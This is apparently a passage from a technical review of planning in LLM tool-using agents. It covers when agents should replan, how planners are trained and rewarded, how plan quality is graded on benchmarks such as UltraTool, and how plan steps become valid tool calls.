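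*Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025) describes a method that falls between the two kinds of plan. The agent first tries to fix a software issue without a prepared plan. It then summarizes that attempt as a short plan containing the main steps, the reasons for them and their limitations, and tries again with the plan in its prompt. The second attempt raised success on SWE-Bench Verified with several models. However, the agent had already explored the code and made its first mistakes when it wrote the plan, so the plan contained information that no plan written at the start could have had.

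## How often to plan, and training models to plan

A plan written later in a task can draw on what the agent has learned since it started. But each new plan uses tokens and time, and may change the agent's direction. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) weigh the benefit against these drawbacks to work out at which steps an agent should write a new plan.

### When a new plan is worth its cost

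Suppose that at step $t$ an agent has the context $c_t$ and an old plan $p_{t-1}$. Let $V(c_t, p)$ be the total reward it can expect from here on if it acts with plan $p$ in view. The "planning advantage" is the average gain from replacing the old plan with a new one, $p_t$:

$$A_{plan}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the new plans the model might write. If these tend to be worse than the old plan, the advantage is negative.

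In the question about Google and Instagram's parent company, the advantage of replanning is about zero after a successful lookup of Instagram, because a new plan would contain the same remaining steps. The advantage is large if the database turns out to have no relation called "parent company". The full planner of Otani and colleagues uses a crude version of the same rule, replanning only after a failed call.

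The cost of a new plan has three parts:

$$C_{plan} = C_{tokens} + C_{latency} + C_{noise}$$

The token cost is the length of the plan times a price per token, and the latency cost is the harm done by the delay. The last term is for instability, the damage an agent does by changing its mind too often:

$$C_{noise} = k_{noise}\, f_p\, (1 - \bar{Q}_p)$$

Here $f_p$ is how often the agent plans, $\bar{Q}_p$ is the average quality of its plans, and $k_{noise}$ is a constant. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.8, planning before every action adds $0.2\,k_{noise}$ of instability, and planning before every fourth action adds a quarter of that. Perfect plans would add none, however often the agent wrote them.

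The agent should write a new plan when the advantage exceeds the cost. No agent calculates this, and Paglieri and colleagues don't put a number on the instability term. That term also partly counts the same harm twice, since a bad new plan already lowers $V$. The account is more useful for explaining why the best planning frequency should vary. An old plan loses value as the agent acts and the world changes. A detailed plan gives more guidance than a general one but loses value faster.

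### Every step, every few steps or never

Paglieri and colleagues tested planning frequency in two games. The first is a graph search in which the agent moves between numbered nodes towards a target and sees only the connections near it. The second, Crafter, is a survival game modelled on Minecraft, in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Llama-3.3-70B, with no extra training, played each game from 100 random starting points. It either never planned or wrote a plan every $k$ steps, with $k$ set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

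Planning at intermediate frequencies scored best in both games. In Crafter, the average score was 0.343 without plans (about 560 tokens written by the agent), 0.379 with a plan every four steps (about 11,500) and 0.349 with a plan at every step (about 38,800). Planning every four steps therefore raised the score by 0.036 but used about 20 times as many tokens as not planning. Picking the best of several frequencies after seeing the scores also slightly inflates the apparent gain.

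The graph search results give some support to the idea of instability. Agents that planned at every step most often returned to the node they had just left. Agents that never planned also did this often, which suggests that a plan keeps an agent on course as long as the agent doesn't keep replacing it.

The pattern did not hold for every model. In the graph search, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse the more it planned, and did best when it made no plan or nearly always made just one, at the start. Llama-3.1-8B got sharply worse at Crafter as it planned more. Some of the damage came from formatting errors rather than strategy. When Gemini planned at every step in Crafter, it sometimes confused the plan tag with the tags it had learned to use for its hidden reasoning. The best frequency therefore depends on both the model and the task, and may be close to zero for a weak planner or an easy task.

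These are moves in a game, not calls to software tools. A move such as "go north" has no schema to satisfy, and the game waits while the agent writes, so the delay does no harm. A robot's surroundings, however, can change while it plans. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a controller that decides whether a simulated robot or drone should replan and how many tokens it may use. In some settings the agents nearly always succeeded even without the controller, so success rates alone would not have shown that replanning calls were missing their time limit. In those settings, the controller reduced the share of calls that missed it from between 85.5% and 100% to between 4.7% and 50%.

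The nearest evidence for software tools is about reasoning in general. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to skip reasoning at steps where its earlier reasoning was still enough to produce the right action. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the trained model skipped reasoning on 52% of its turns and completed 65.1% of the tasks. The same model with ordinary training completed 65.3% and used nearly twice as many reasoning tokens. On questions that required searching for information, the model trained to skip reasoning did so on only 6% of turns, though it wrote less on the others. This may be because search results keep changing what the agent needs to do next, while one piece of reasoning can cover several steps of a routine in an app.

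Instructions alone don't seem to teach a model when to plan. When Paglieri and colleagues told models to plan "only when necessary", they tended to plan always or never. Cheng and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen model an optional "think" tool, and it completed 43.6% of the AppWorld tasks, compared with 46.2% when it reasoned before acting in the usual way. Software can make the choice instead. *M-Plan* (2026) describes an agent that receives hints only at selected steps. On simulated household tasks, the agent used nearly 70% fewer tokens for a given amount of success than a system that gives a hint at every step.

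### Plans as training data

Because prompting failed, Paglieri and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to decide when to plan in Crafter. The 70B model first played 1,024 games as a teacher, writing a plan every two to 12 steps. The researchers then fine-tuned the small model to imitate these games. One version learned from the plans and the actions, and another from the same actions with every plan deleted. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning, which rewarded each for its own results in the game. For comparison, they trained two more versions using reinforcement learning without fine-tuning them first.

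| Training | Score without plans | Score with plans | Tokens without plans | Tokens with plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.286 | 0.343 | 992 | 1,870 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 | 505 | 10,819 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 | 878 | 1,714 |

The student model did better when trained on the teacher's plans and actions than on the same actions alone. One likely reason is that the teacher chose its actions based on a plan, so an action such as walking east looks arbitrary without it. But the student trained with plans also wrote plans when it played, and used about twice as many tokens. Training a model on plans and then preventing it from writing any would separate the effects of training on plans and writing them.

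Reinforcement learning alone didn't teach the model to plan. Without fine-tuning first, the model wrote far more and scored lower than the version that never planned. When it was fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, it outscored the 70B model's best setting and wrote 85% fewer tokens, although the 70B model had no training in the game.

The training objective has room for a charge on planning:

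$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(R_t - d_t\, C_{tokens,t}\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $R_t$ is the reward from the game at step $t$, and $d_t$ is 1 if the agent writes a plan at that step and 0 if it doesn't. The discount factor $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less. In early trials, penalties often made agents stop planning altogether, so Paglieri and colleagues dropped them. Even without the penalties, the agents came to plan less often and more briefly. In a separate test, penalizing each token of a plan reduced planning further but hardly changed the score. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that trained agents absorb the planning into their parameters. If so, much of a written plan's value may lie in training, and an agent already trained on the game may not need to write one.

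The agent trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning was also the best at following plans that people wrote, and it made fewer mistakes in combat than earlier versions. With a person supplying plans, such as where to put a crafting table and furnace, it mined a diamond and completed the game, which no agent managed alone. The win came after about 20 attempts, so the result doesn't show that the agent could do this reliably. Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning did not make the model steerable with human plans. When the agent made its own plans, it often abandoned them. As graded by GPT-5 mini, it completed 20% of them within 15 steps, replaced another 41% for a good reason, and did neither with the remaining two fifths or so.

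### When the planner doesn't know the website

The Crafter agent uses one model to plan and act. Other researchers train a separate planner and leave the acting to an executor. Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this for web browsing in *Plan-and-Act*, with a separate copy of Llama-3.3-70B for each role. They tested the agents on 165 tasks on copies of sites such as GitLab and Reddit. Because they varied the planner and the executor independently, their results partly separate the effect of a plan from the effect of training. The table gives success rates in percent.

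| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 37.0 |
| Untrained | 14.2 | 23.6 |
| Trained on the benchmark's 1,113 examples | 22.4 | 20.6 |
| Trained on synthetic browsing runs as well | 24.2 | 30.3 |
| Trained on 15,000 more synthetic plans | 29.6 | 43.6 |
| As above, with a new plan after every action | 44.2 | 53.9 |

Adding an untrained planner to an untrained executor raised success by 4.4 percentage points, or about seven tasks. Adding the same planner to a trained executor lowered success by 13.4 points. Erdogan and colleagues think that the planner didn't know the websites and that its plans confused the trained executor, which did.

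With the first 10,000 extra plans, a planner beat the trained executor working alone for the first time, by 2.4 points. The other 5,000 widened the lead to almost seven points. That gain reflects both having a plan and much more training, some of it aimed at the kinds of task the system had failed. The executor working alone never got equivalent extra training. It got 923 extra browsing runs, which raised its success rate by just 0.6 points, so more examples of actions probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

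Writing a new plan after every action added another 10.3 points. Erdogan and colleagues compared this only with a single plan at the start, not with a plan every few steps, so the result may not contradict those from Crafter. Replanning lets the agent include details that the first plan couldn't, such as the contributor's name in the task "follow the top contributor to this project". Some of the gain must also come from the extra training examples on replanning and from running a 70B planner before each action. Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that replanning after every action is slow and suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

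### Rewarding a plan for what it adds

The Plan-and-Act planner learned by imitating example plans, whether or not those plans would have helped a particular executor. In *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested example plans on two executors before using them to train their planner, EAGLET. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote a plan for each training task from a record of a good solution. The executors then tried each task with and without its plan. Both were versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which had already been trained with reinforcement learning on these kinds of tasks. Si and colleagues discarded any plan that made either executor do worse and fine-tuned the planner on the rest.

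The planner then had reinforcement learning of its own. Let $r_0$ be the share of the task that an executor completes without the plan and $r_p$ the share it completes with it, and let $n$ and $m$ be the numbers of steps it takes in the two cases. The reward from that executor is

$$R = \begin{cases} (1+\alpha)^{\,n-m} & \text{if } r_p > r_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the planner receives the sum for both executors, plus a small reward for correct formatting. With $\alpha = 0.2$, as in the main experiments, a plan that improves the result and shortens the run from 12 steps to nine earns $1.2^3 \approx 1.73$. If the run grows to 15 steps instead, the plan earns about 0.58.

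This is close to the planning advantage, except that it compares a plan with no plan. A plan earns zero whether it ruins a run, makes no difference, or only saves steps on a task the executor could already finish. With one run on each side, the planner may also be rewarded for luck. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) averages several runs, lets the measured gain go below zero, and multiplies it by a separate score for the quality of the reasoning. On programming problems, planners trained this way led to scores 2.0 to 2.6 points higher than planners rewarded only for the final result. Those problems involved no tool calls, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the measured gain from that of the quality score.

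Si and colleagues tested EAGLET on simulated science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. Average scores out of 100 rose from 39.5 to 59.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 75.5 to 82.2 for GPT-4.1 and from 84.5 to 88.1 for GPT-5. In a further test on the household tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 75.5 with no plan, 79.5 with plans it wrote itself and 84.0 with EAGLET's plans. Roughly half of that improvement therefore came with an ordinary plan and the rest with the trained planner, although the planner was a much smaller model than GPT-4.1.

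The training probably added knowledge of the household tasks, which GPT-4.1 then received through the plan. The planner still helped the executor that had already been trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning, raising its score from 82.8 to 87.6 across the three benchmarks. With EAGLET's plans, GPT-5 took an average of 9.4 steps instead of 11.4, so the executors weren't improving simply by working for longer.

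Si and colleagues also report that training the planner takes about 50 rounds of reinforcement learning, compared with 400 for training an executor. But the stronger of the two executors used in the reward has itself been through that longer training, so the method saves training only if such an executor is already available.

### A planner that writes dependency graphs

*Beyond ReAct* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies the setting closest to ordinary tool use. Its planner, a version of Qwen3 with up to 8 billion parameters, reads a request and a list of tools and writes the whole plan as a dependency graph. DeepSeek-V3 produced the training data from a library of 4,535 tools. The model wrote a workflow, then a request to fit the workflow, and finally a new plan from the request alone. This last plan became the reference answer.

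The planner was fine-tuned on 3,000 examples, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the reference graph. Unlike EAGLET's reward, this one doesn't measure whether the plan works. A graph that is badly formed or contains a loop scores −10, and one with a disconnected step scores −2. Any other graph scores five times its F1 on the arrows, plus 5 if it matches the reference exactly, so a perfect graph scores 10. The example question has three arrows. If the planner gets all three right but adds an unnecessary one from the Google lookup to the Instagram lookup, its F1 is 0.86 and its reward is only 4.3, although the plan would give the same answer slightly later.

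Wei and colleagues tested complete systems on StableToolBench, which simulates and stores the responses of online tools so that every agent faces the same conditions. With GPT-4o as the executor, their 8B planner solved 59.8% of the solvable tasks, compared with 48.2% for GPT-4 with ReAct. They conclude that a good planning strategy can matter more than the model's raw ability.

The comparison doesn't establish that, because it includes no GPT-4o agent using ReAct. Some or all of the 11.6 points could come from the newer executor. GPT-3.5 scored almost the same as GPT-4 with ReAct (47.9%), so a better model may not help much on this benchmark, but this may not hold for GPT-4o. The comparison with LLMCompiler (36.2%) is even less conclusive, because LLMCompiler ran on ToolLLaMA, a much weaker model.

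Comparing the trained planners with one another is safer. With the same executor, the system solved 51.9% of tasks with a 1.7B planner, 56.3% with a 4B planner and 59.8% with the 8B planner. Better planning seems to have raised task completion, but none of these figures shows what the executor would have done without a plan.

Systems that used more computation also got better results than the trained planner. With a tree search, GPT-4 solved 70.3% of the tasks, but it averaged between six and 18 steps, depending on the type of task, compared with 2.3 for the planner's system. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that another system, which calls tools in parallel over several rounds, also solves more tasks than theirs because it can correct itself along the way.

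### Training the first step of a web search

A fairer test of training gives every agent the same base model and tools. *WebAnchor* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that search the web and read pages to answer hard questions. Accuracy was 24 to 31 points lower when an agent's first step was wrong, though some of that gap must exist because questions with a harder first step are also harder to answer overall.

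All of their agents could plan in their reasoning, so the experiment varied only the training. One group had ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the right final answer. A second group practised the opening step alone and then the whole task, with the same reward. The third group followed the same two stages as the second, but a language model scored each opening plan on criteria such as how well it divided up the task and chose its tools.

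On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, the 30B model scored 44.0%, 43.3% and 46.0% respectively. On GAIA, a broader set of questions for assistants, it scored 75.8%, 74.8% and 76.4%. Extra practice on the first step therefore didn't help by itself, and the scores for plan quality may have added a little. The 7B model gained more from the full method than from ordinary training, with rises of 5.3 points on BrowseComp and 4.8 on GAIA. But on GAIA it did slightly better when the reward for its first step depended only on the final answer (38.5% against 37.8%), so the plan scores can't explain that gain.

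## How plan quality is measured and how much it matters

When Yu and colleagues rewarded web-search agents for the quality of their opening plans, final accuracy rose only a little. Good plans may help less than expected, or the scores may have missed what makes a plan good. The four main ways to grade a plan are to have a judge score it, compare it with a reference plan, check whether its steps are possible, and see whether an executor given the plan completes the task. These methods can give conflicting results for the same plan.

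### What each kind of grade misses

The judge is usually a language model with a rubric, a written list of criteria such as whether the plan covers everything the user asked for. It can read ordinary prose and accept a plan that nobody anticipated. But it judges only the plan's text, so it may give top marks to a plan that can't be carried out. For example, a plan to compare Google with Instagram's parent might rely on a "parent company" relation that the database doesn't have.

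Comparison with a reference is more consistent, but it works best when only one plan is right. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) uses problems with a single solution for two of its three kinds of task, planning trips and finding a time for a meeting. In one example, a traveller wants to spend seven days in Reykjavik, four in London and five in Bucharest within a 14-day trip, and to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The only direct flights connect Reykjavik with London and London with Bucharest. If a travel day counts for both cities, the only solution is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. Software can then check whether the model's plan is identical to the reference. The best model in June 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, solved 34.8% of the trips, although the prompt contained all the flight information.

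Most tasks for tool-using agents have several good plans. The four calls in the Google and Instagram example can run in three orders, since the lookup of Google only has to come before the comparison. A grader that accepted only one exact list would reject two of them. The dependency graphs that Wei and colleagues used for their reward avoid this problem, because all three orders have the same graph. But a model that can identify Meta as Instagram's owner without a tool call could look up Meta directly and finish in three calls. That shorter plan is also correct, but it would lose marks for not matching the reference.

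Software can check a plan without a reference if it has a formal description of what must be true before each action and what the action changes. It accepts any plan whose steps are all possible and lead to the goal. Tool schemas contain much less information. Software can use them to catch a tool that doesn't exist or an argument of the wrong type, but it would accept a plan to compare Google with Instagram itself, which answers the wrong question.

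Running a plan is the most direct test of its quality. EAGLET's reward depends on whether an executor does better with the plan than without it. But the result also depends on the executor. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, three models received human-written plans for the same web tasks. GPT-5-nano completed 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) reports that web agents generally scored higher when one model planned and another acted than when one model did both.

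Chance can also make a plan seem better or worse than it is when the plan is run only once. Li and colleagues ran each of their supplied plans twice under identical conditions. With GPT-5.4-mini, what the agent looked up first, or whether it looked anything up, differed between the two runs in 6% to 18% of cases, depending on the tasks and the plan.

### How UltraTool grades a plan

UltraTool, a benchmark that Huang, Zhong and colleagues introduced in *Planning, Creation, Usage* (January 2024), grades natural-language plans separately from tool use. It has 5,824 examples in 22 domains, with 2,032 tools. Huang and colleagues started with requests, whereas most earlier benchmarks started with a set of tools and had a model invent requests that would use them. Experts in areas such as flights, hotels and alarms wrote complex requests and suggested tools that might help. GPT-4 added variations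 and harder versions, and people removed any that didn't match real needs.

GPT-4 then wrote a plan for each request without a toolset, so that gaps in the available tools wouldn't affect how it divided the task. Next, it compared the plan with the tools the experts had suggested and wrote descriptions of any that were missing. It then refined the plan with the full toolset in view, splitting, merging and adding steps until each was either a single tool call or something a language model could do by itself. The refined plan also had to state the values a tool needed before the step that called it. Finally, GPT-4 filled in the tool calls, and six human experts corrected the results.

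In one of these plans, for moving an alarm, the agent notes the old time, calls a tool to change it, and confirms that the change worked. Only the middle step is a tool call. The plans average 12.3 steps, counting the headings that group them, but 2.7 tool calls.

In the planning test, a model receives the request and one worked example, but no tools. GPT-4 grades the resulting plan on six criteria:

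- Accuracy: the plan matches what the user wants, with no invented demands.
- Completeness: it covers every task and constraint in the request.
- Executability: the steps are reasonable and come in an order that makes each one possible.
- Syntactic soundness: the grammar is correct.
- Structural rationality: the steps form a well-organized tree of main steps and sub-steps.
- Efficiency: the plan is concise, without needless detail.

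The judge compares each plan with the reference plan, giving 1 to 10 points for each criterion and then an overall score. Its instructions set the reference at 8 and reserve 9 and 10 for plans that are significantly better. The published scores are out of 100, so a plan as good as the reference gets about 80.

"Executability" here is the judge's opinion, since nobody runs the plan. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because GPT-4 could see the tools when it refined the reference plan, while the tested model has never seen them. GPT-4 also drafted the references, judged the plans, and was one of the 14 models tested, so it may have favored plans written in its own style.

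To test GPT-4 as a judge, Huang and colleagues had human experts score 140 samples, drawn from all 14 models, using the same criteria and references. The experts' scores correlated strongly with GPT-4's, which is good evidence that GPT-4 applies the rubric much as people do. It doesn't show that plans with high scores work, because neither the experts nor GPT-4 carried them out.

### Similar plans, very different tool use

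The table shows some of the English results. "All tools right" is the percentage of requests for which the model chose the correct tool from a list of eight at every step that needed one. The last column shows how closely the model's tool arguments matched the reference.

| Model | Plan score | All tools right | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 65.44 | 0.70 | 2.14 |
| Vicuna-13B | 69.64 | 26.60 | 46.29 |
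| LLaMA2-70B | 69.72 | 40.20 | 43.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.74 | 69.00 | 73.47 |
| Qwen-72B | 72.93 | 71.80 | 63.51 |
| GPT-4 | 74.07 | 79.30 | 83.32 |

LLaMA2-7B's plans scored 65.44, less than nine points below GPT-4's, but it chose all the right tools in only 0.70% of its answers. The gap between these two scores is partly due to their different scales, since even a worthless plan gets at least 10. It is also partly due to formatting. The planning test accepted ordinary text, while the tool tests required JSON, and only 31.1% of LLaMA2-7B's answers to the selection test were valid JSON. But if the malformed answers all scored zero, the model still chose all the right tools in only about 2% of the valid ones.

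Vicuna-13B and GPT-3.5 give a cleaner comparison because their plan scores are only 0.1 points apart and nearly all their answers to the selection test were valid JSON. GPT-3.5 still chose all the right tools more than twice as often. Writing a plan that the judge scored highly and choosing tools for its steps were clearly separate skills in these models. All of them are now old, and current ones should make far fewer formatting errors.

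UltraTool can't show whether planning helps an agent finish a task. In the later tests, including those with missing tools, every model works from the reference plan rather than its own, so a bad plan can't cause a bad tool choice. The tools are only descriptions that can't be run, and no test has a model attempt the request without a plan. Huang and colleagues base their design on the idea that planning simplifies a task, but they don't test that idea.

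### High grades and successful agents

Later studies compared plan grades with results. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, a model graded plans from 0 to 3 on how well they suited the goal and the environment. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text game set in a household. Across individual tasks, the correlation between a plan's grade and the agent's success was never stronger than 0.181, so the grade accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success.

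Average plan scores also didn't track completion rates across systems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's plans averaged 2.84 in two systems. One revised the remaining plan as it went and completed 64% of the tasks. The other, an ordinary ReAct agent with the plan in its prompt, completed 48%, compared with 44% for the same agent without a plan. In a third system, the agent carried out several candidate plans and a judge picked the best result. Those plans averaged only 2.53, but the system completed 91% of the tasks, probably in large part because it had several attempts.

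These figures don't prove that plan quality is unimportant, because the grades varied too little to predict much. All but one of the average grades were above 2.4. If nearly all the plans were adequate, other factors would decide which tasks succeeded. A fairer test of the rubric would use a wider range of plans, including some with a missing or impossible step.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* shows that similarity to a reference plan can also mislead. Its reference plans came from expert annotations of 104 tasks on live websites. GPT-5-nano wrote plans in ordinary language, and a judge matched their steps to those in the reference plans. In the initial plans, 70.6% of the steps matched. After the agent had tried the task and replanned, only 65.0% did, but the agent completed more of its subgoals and more tasks. The new plans could use what the agent had found on the websites, which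 the reference plans didn't cover.

Some of the original mismatch was probably also harmless, since GPT-5-nano had split 29.5% of the human steps into several smaller ones and left out only 4.2%. Agents still did better with the human plans than with the model's first prose plans, so quality mattered to some extent. But even with the human plans, GPT-5-nano completed only 36.4% of tasks, which leaves many failures that an ordinary good plan couldn't prevent.

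### Two abilities behind one planning score

A single grade for planning may also combine skills that don't develop together. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, analysed how 11 open-weight models answered 1,040 formal planning questions, with software checking every answer. In July 2026 they reported that two abilities explained the results better than one. Their statistical model estimates the chance that respondent $i$ (an AI model under a given kind of prompt) answers question $j$ correctly as

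$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1})\,\sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2})$$

where the two $\theta$ are its abilities, the two $b$ are the question's difficulties, and $\sigma$ turns each difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A respondent with a 90% chance on the first part and a 20% chance on the second has only an 18% chance overall.

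The first ability, "operational reasoning", is working out whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second, "structural enumeration", is working out which situations can be reached and what every route to the goal must pass through. In the Google and Instagram example, seeing that `Relate` needs the Instagram entry takes operational reasoning. Working out whether any combination of the available tools could lead to the answer is closer to structural enumeration. Larger models and written reasoning improved performance on operational reasoning but hardly improved it on structural enumeration.

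The second ability improved predictions only modestly, raising the share of held-out answers predicted correctly from 84.7% to 86.1%. The questions were formal puzzles without tools, and the largest models had 27 billion parameters, so the division may differ in the strongest agents.

Scores in the study also depended heavily on the test format. On questions about which actions could ever become possible, models using written reasoning were right 63.0% of the time when the answer was yes or no and 69.0% of the time in multiple choice, but only 2.8% of the time when they had to produce the answer themselves. Guessing explains some of the gap, especially for yes-or-no questions, but a test of recognizing good answers can still greatly overstate a model's ability to produce them. For the same reason, a model may be a competent judge of plans it couldn't have written. Qwen3.5-27B, for instance,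 correctly answered 93.1% of the questions about checking a given plan. Judging ordinary tool plans is harder because the judge isn't given all the rules.

### Swapping in a weaker model

Another way to estimate how much planning matters is to make the planning worse and measure how far the success rate falls. Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, did this in November 2026 with 600 simulated business tasks from AutomationBench, covering sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. An agent succeeds at a task only if the final state passes every check.

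The researchers split each turn of the agent into three roles. The planning model decides whether to search for tools, use one or finish. If it decides to use a tool, the selection model picks one from those the searches have found, and the execution model fills in the arguments. Claude Opus 5.5 first filled all three roles, and then a weaker Claude model replaced it in one role at a time. Each agent began from the same starting state but saw the results of its own actions, so an early mistake could affect everything that followed. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

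| Role of the weaker model | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 33 |
| Planning | 19 | 28 |
| Selection | 26 | 32 |
| Execution | 23 | 30 |

Replacing the planning model lowered the success rate more than replacing the model in either of the other two roles. This was true in all six domains when Haiku was the replacement. With Sonnet, replacing the planner gave the lowest or joint lowest rate in each domain. Cao and Liu conclude that planning is the main bottleneck. However, the gap between replacing the planner and replacing the executor is small, at four percentage points with Haiku and two with Sonnet, and each agent tried each task only once. The paper's text also gives different figures from its table. In the text, success falls from 29% to 15% when Haiku plans, though the order of the three roles is the same in both.

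The planning model in this experiment acts on every turn, while the other two models act only when the agent uses a tool. It writes every search query and decides when to use a tool and when to stop. A bad query can keep the other two models from seeing the right tool, and stopping too early ends the task regardless of what they could have done. But the planning model doesn't write a list of steps or specify what a tool should achieve. The selection model has to infer the tool's purpose from the history, so it does some of what people normally call planning. The experiment therefore tests control of the whole workflow and can't show what a natural-language plan adds.

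Cao and Liu's other result is closer to a test of written guidance. They gave single-model agents an Opus-written description of typical workflows in each domain and a fixed library of relevant tools. Success rose from 33% to 55% for Opus, from 26% to 53% for Sonnet and from 14% to 38% for Haiku. Haiku with this help did better than Opus without it. But the library contained the tools listed in the test tasks' own specifications, and the agents no longer had to search for any, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the guidance and how much from the tools. On human-resources tasks, where knowing the tools should have helped just as much, Haiku's success fell from 9% to 4%.

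*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested planners that write sub-tasks for an executor and found that a weak planner reduced performance more than a weak executor did. In *Select-Then-Decompose*, by contrast, a larger executor helped more than a larger planner on mathematics problems. Whether the planner or the executor matters more probably depends on which job is harder for the models used and on how much of a poor plan the executor can repair.

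Whether planning or execution appears to be the bottleneck also depends on where researchers draw the line between them. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* identifies execution as the bottleneck, apparently the opposite of what Cao and Liu found. But its executor, even when given a human plan, still had to choose each action and respond when a page didn't change as expected. Cao and Liu would count part of that work as planning. The web agents' errors were often basic. About 34% of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its attempts to go straight to a web address led to nonexistent pages.

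## Turning the steps of a plan into valid tool calls

Even a good plan has to become a series of requests that software accepts. Take one line from a plan for the Google and Instagram question: "Find out how many people that company employs." "That company" is Instagram's parent, which an earlier step has found. With one of the database tools that Otani and colleagues used, and with made-up argument names, the call might be:

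```
{"name": "QueryAttr", "arguments": {"entity": "$2", "attribute": "employee_counts"}}
```

`QueryAttr` reads one attribute of an entry, and `$2` stands for the result of the step that found the parent company.

### From a sentence to a call

The model first has to decide whether the step needs a tool. It may use a figure for Meta that it remembers from training, which could be years out of date. It can also look for a tool when it doesn't need one, such as to compare two numbers it already has. Huang and colleagues tested this decision separately in UltraTool. GPT-4 judged 90.9% of steps correctly, but it got every step right in only 62.5% of plans. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 76.3% and 15.2%.

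Then the model has to choose the tool. `QueryAttr` is right here, but `Relate`, which follows a relation from one entry to others, can look just as suitable. If the database links people to their employers, `Relate` would lead from Meta to the people who work there, and another tool, `Count`, would count them. That count would include only employees who have their own entries.

The arguments can be wrong even when the tool is right. If the model asks for `employees` and the database uses the name `employee_counts`, a tool that requires an exact match returns nothing. In the main experiment by Otani and colleagues, the tool looked for a matching name and, if it found nothing suitable, returned the ten most similar names so the agent could pick one on its next attempt. Switching the matching off lowered accuracy by about five to 18 points on GraphQ but hardly changed it on WebQSP. Wording can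 also cause text searches to fail, since a search for who "owns" Instagram may miss a page that says Meta "acquired" it.

Some tool-call arguments come from the results of earlier steps. If the model writes `$1`, which is Instagram, instead of `$2`, the call is still valid and returns Instagram's own employee count if the database has one. A reference to a step that doesn't exist is easier to catch.

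Finally, the call needs valid syntax. A missing bracket or a sentence before the JSON can be enough for the software to reject the call.

Software detects a missing bracket immediately, and an unknown attribute name usually produces an error or an empty result. But the count of Meta's listed employees and the figure for Instagram's own staff both look like ordinary answers, so a call that returns the wrong one is harder to detect.

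### Steps and tools of different sizes

In the example, one line of the plan becomes one call, but lines and calls often don't correspond one to one. "Find out how many people Instagram's parent company employs" is a single step that needs three calls (`Find`, `Relate` and `QueryAttr`), while a single `SelectBetween` call can cover three lines of a plan. An executor that makes one call per line would stop too early in the first case and make unnecessary calls in the second.

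Web agents have the same problem. One of the human plans in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* has a single step for limiting a car search to Audis made between 1992 and 2015. On a typical website, the agent has to choose the make, the first year and the last year separately. A planner could list each action, but then the plan would depend on page details the planner may not have seen.

Developers can also change the tools. *CIPO* (2026) packages recurring sequences of calls as "skills" that an agent can run in one step. In successful runs on one benchmark, several such sequences appeared more than 100 times. A skill helps when its built-in procedure fits the current sub-task. One that finds a company's parent and reads its employee count would save a call or two here, but it wouldn't help compare revenues. Giving agents the skills and training them in the usual way didn't teach them when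 to use one, so *CIPO* trains this choice directly.

*HTAA* (2026) goes further and puts another agent inside the tool. The planner hands over a whole sub-task in one call, and the "agent tool" runs several ordinary tools and combines their results. A language model selects which tools to wrap, preferring those that the planner uses often or gets wrong. Simple, predictable tools stay as they are, because wrapping them would add delay and make their behavior less consistent. The planner can then write a shorter plan, but the agent tool still has to produce the individual calls, and it can make the same mistakes where the planner can't see them.

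### Where plans first go wrong

*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured which kind of mistake comes first. It gave 14 models 233 disaster-response tasks and descriptions of 26 tools for jobs such as predicting flood depth or assessing damage to buildings. Some tools are easy to confuse, such as one that detects objects in fog and another that detects them in low light. The tasks need one to nine calls each, and 2.5 on average. The model writes the whole plan in JSON, and the plan counts as correct only if every tool, input, output and dependency matches the reference.

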